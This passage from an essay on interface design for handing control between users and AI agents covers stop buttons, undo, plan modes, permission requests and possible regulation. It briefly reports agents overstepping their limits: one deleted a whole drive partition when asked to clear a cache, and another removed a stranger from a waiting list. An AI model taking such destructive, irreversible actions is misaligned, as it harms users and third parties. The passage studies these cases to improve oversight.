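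A user also needs to know which process a button will stop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that when several automated processes run at once, the interface help users quickly reach the one they want to change. Google's two "Stop" buttons would be easier to tell apart if they were labeled "Stop browsing" and "Cancel the whole task".

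Yan's second requirement is to make the result of stopping visible. One Codex user stopped a stalled process that was condensing the conversation, but the user's next message started it again. Yan recommends that a stop produce a lasting change of state, and that the interface distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones. The takeover model adds a third outcome, "unknown":

| Outcome | What the harness knows | What the shop owner should do |
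|---|---|---|
| Completed | The script finished | Check that the prices are right |
| Cancelled | The script never started | Nothing |
| Unknown | The script started, but the harness ended it or lost contact with it | Check which prices changed before trying again |

An accurate interface would show "unknown" fairly often, which makes work for the user. The harness can reduce this work by reading the prices back from the shop. It can also attach a unique number to each order, so that websites that support this don't place the order twice if it is sent again.

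Yan makes two further recommendations about actions that don't stop, or don't start, when the user expects:

- Repeating tasks should show how many times they have run and what will end them. One user limited a schedule to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs.
- When the software blocks an action the user has authorised, it should give a reason and let the user approve that one action. The Codex users who couldn't delete their own files had no way to do this. The risk is that users will start approving such exceptions automatically.

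The interface should offer "Undo" only if the harness has kept what it would need to reverse the action. Wang and colleagues argue that an action is reversible only if someone designed it that way beforehand. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A harness could move files to the recycle bin or copy them first, which would use more storage and take longer. But another agent, while testing a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

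### Handing back and resuming

The handback button should show the permission mode, as in the repaired takeover model, and anything the harness is about to repeat. This follows from Yan's third requirement, that interfaces show which state a recovery restores. The Codex user who found an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button needed to know what pressing it would replay. Yan also wants interfaces to separate restoring the conversation from restoring files or outside systems. Going back to an earlier message doesn't restore the shop's earlier prices.

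In the shop, the text beside the button might read, "The price script will start again from the first product. The agent will ask first." The harness can guarantee both because it stores the interrupted command and enforces the permission mode. It can't guarantee what the language model will do afterwards, so the text shouldn't present the agent's plan as settled.

If the agent looks again after the handback, as in the repaired model, it needs a few more seconds and some computing, and more of both if it has to revisit a dozen product pages. The owner could check the harness's list of changes and remove anything private before the agent receives it, but this adds a step.

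A short explanation when control changes hands might also help. In one of the test modes in *ProSoftArena*, an agent that requests a person's help has to give its reason and describe exactly what it needs. A person handing back control could similarly write, "I corrected these twelve prices. Don't change them." The language model may not follow that instruction, so to protect the corrections reliably, the harness would have to block changes to those products. It could block only the actions it can intercept, and a script that connects to the shop directly might get around it.

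### Removing a mode instead of displaying it

Removing a mode prevents users from being confused about it. OpenDev originally had a plan mode, in which the agent could read a project but not change it. The agent entered and left this mode by calling tools, and sometimes it failed to leave. The session then stayed read-only until the user intervened.

Bui replaced this arrangement with a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for a particular job. The subagent has tools to explore the project but not to edit it. It returns a plan, which the user can approve or send back for revision. The main agent always keeps its editing tools, so it can't get stuck without them. In a formal model, this change would remove a mode and all the transitions into and out of it.

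The user may still be unsure whether the next message will lead to a plan or to changes. OpenDev has a command that selects planning for the next request, but it can also start planning by itself when a request seems to call for it, such as one asking it to "design" something. The subagent starts without the earlier conversation, so the main agent has to pass on any restrictions the user has set. Sun and colleagues found that handoffs between agents can weaken such restrictions. Bui presents the redesign as an engineering lesson, not as the result of an experiment with users.

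*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Excel agent that keeps the plan mode but makes it obvious. A prominent button switches the mode on and off, and the agent starts editing only after the user clicks "Execute Plan". At first, a single agent had instructions for both planning and editing, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it should have been planning. The researchers therefore split the work between two agents with different tools.

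Twenty-four people each did one task with the plan mode and one without it, such as creating a household budget or choosing a film from a list:

| Average per task | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns of conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Text generated by the language model | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

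The finished spreadsheets were similar. Participants preferred the plan mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration, but said it drew more of their attention to the tool. Fourteen spoke positively about being able to edit the plan, but only two edited it directly, and only six ran part of the plan before committing to the rest.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that controls can be worth having even if people seldom use them, because they give users a sense of control. This is a reasonable argument about satisfaction, but the shop owner's banner also gave a sense of control. The study compared preferences, conversations and spreadsheets. It did not test whether participants knew what the agent could do at a given moment. Microsoft has since released the feature in Excel.

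Some modes are harder to remove. An agent that always asked for permission would have no permission modes, but few people would want to use it for a long task. Takeover itself is sometimes avoidable. For example, Son and colleagues' Cleo lets the person and the agent edit together, though this requires keeping track of who changed what.

### Will anyone read it?

Adding indicators helps only if people notice them, and pilots often miss even highlighted mode changes. Recent design guidance reflects this tension. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose 14 rules of thumb based on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of feedback from practitioners. Several bear directly on takeovers:

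- The display should always show the current mode, how the system behaves in it, and what would make the system leave it.
- Users should be able to predict what the automation will do next.
- Users should be able to take full control.
- The display should reveal when the automation's picture of the world is wrong, even if the automation can't detect this. The shop's panel could show the price in the agent's history beside the current one.

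But another of their rules is that technology should interrupt people as little as possible, because a misleading interruption can make them perform worse. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how strongly they intervene. Four of their levels could apply to a takeover:

| Level | Effect on the user | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying | Information is available | The current permission mode |
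| Highlighting | Draws attention to something | A command that is still running |
| Interrupting | Requires an acknowledgement | A cancelled order that may have gone through |
| Hard stop | Prevents work until a condition holds | No editing while the price script is running |

The repaired takeover model hard-stops every running command, which makes sense for the price script but not for a web server. A designer could reserve hard stops for commands that can change what the person is about to edit, if the harness can identify those commands. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules still need testing in practice.

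An interface can limit the number of indicators by showing only information that changes the user's predictions, which Heymann and Degani's merging procedure can identify. For example, if the harness always refreshes the agent's view at handback, the user doesn't need an indicator for whether that view is out of date. However, the procedure assumes that the user is paying attention.

Designers can also put information where the user is already looking. Pizziol and colleagues' experiment gives this some indirect support, since the pilots noticed the disconnection while watching the altimeter but mostly missed the unexpected climb while they were busy. A person about to return control has to find the handback button, so they are more likely to notice a label there than one in a corner of the screen, at least until the label becomes familiar.

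A third option is to make the user respond before continuing. The evidence from permission requests is discouraging. In Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, participants supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Yan compared how often people approved those seven when the software asked them:

| How the software handled permissions | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
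|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 40% |
| A language model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance, and "ask" rules produced requests | 67% |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action no longer received requests about it. Those who still received requests may already have been more permissive. Still, asking less often didn't seem to make people more careful, and all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

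Users can click "Allow" without understanding the request. A better check would make them choose between real alternatives, such as "Stop the price script" and "Let it finish before I edit". People may engage with questions about their own task, since Kumar and colleagues' participants answered 88 of the 99 questions that the planning agent asked, although they were trying a new tool while a researcher watched. Checks like this would probably work best if they appeared only in the few states where a mistake could do damage.

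### Testing the design on people

Pizziol and colleagues tested only the mode changes that their analysis flagged. A study of agent takeovers should also include states that the formal model classifies as safe, to check whether people make fewer mistakes in them.

Researchers would first build the model and publish its predictions. They would then replace the language model with a script, so that every participant saw the same session, and pause the session at chosen moments. At each pause, they would ask the participant what will change in the next minute if the participant does nothing, and whether the agent will ask before its first action after a handback. Participants should be able to answer "I don't know", because being unsure is not mode confusion.

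Comparing error rates between the two kinds of state wouldn't be quite enough, because sessions with a running script might simply be harder to follow. Testing two interfaces would help to separate these explanations:

| What is running just after "Take over" | With the old banner | With the new panel |
|---|---|---|
| The price script | Flagged: many errors expected | Not flagged: few errors expected |
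| Nothing | Not flagged: few errors expected | Not flagged: few errors expected |

If errors were common only when the old banner was displayed while a script was running, the interface would be the likely cause. If they were just as common with the new panel, people either hadn't read it or hadn't understood it. Frequent errors in a state the analysis hadn't flagged would be especially informative, because they would reveal a belief missing from the analyst's mental model.

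The study wouldn't have to be large. If 40% of answers were wrong in flagged states and 20% in unflagged ones, researchers would need about 80 independent answers from each kind of state for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Participants could answer more than once, but one person's answers tend to be similar, so 20 people answering four times in each kind of state would be too few.

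The questions could distort the result by prompting participants to check for running commands, much as direct questions helped some of Sarter and Woods' pilots remember. The researchers should therefore leave some participants unquestioned and record whether they edit prices too early. Others could answer with the screen hidden, so that they report what they had noticed instead of looking up the answer. The researchers could also test people after a week of sessions in which a takeover nearly always stopped everything, since Javaux's account predicts that they would have forgotten the exception by then.

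### Should regulators require these features?

Companies might not make such changes voluntarily. Feng and colleagues propose regulating the interfaces of AI agents, much as existing laws require marketing emails to have an unsubscribe button. They identify six features that rules could cover:

- visible reasoning, plans and actions
- ways to interrupt the agent or take over
- a watch mode for sensitive sites
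- rules that users can set for the agent
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display of whether the agent's sandbox is still working properly

They recommend starting with the features that companies have the least incentive to build. Many products already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show the condition of the sandbox. Companies may also have little incentive to mark actions as "unknown", since this makes a product look less reliable than one that shows "cancelled".

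Regulators would need to specify what a takeover button does. The shop owner already had one, so a rule that only required the button would not have helped. To test an interface, an evaluator could start a long-running command, take over, and check whether the interface lists the command and whether the user can cancel it without relying on the language model. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators could check compliance. Whoever does the checks would have to repeat them for new releases.

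Interface rules can also backfire, so Feng and colleagues want regulators to measure how the rules affect users. They point out that requiring someone to watch an agent doesn't guarantee that the person will pay attention. Yan's results suggest a similar problem with mandatory approval requests, which could give companies a record of consent without making users much safer. A requirement for a working cancel command is easier to justify now, because evaluators can test it without knowing what users notice or believe.
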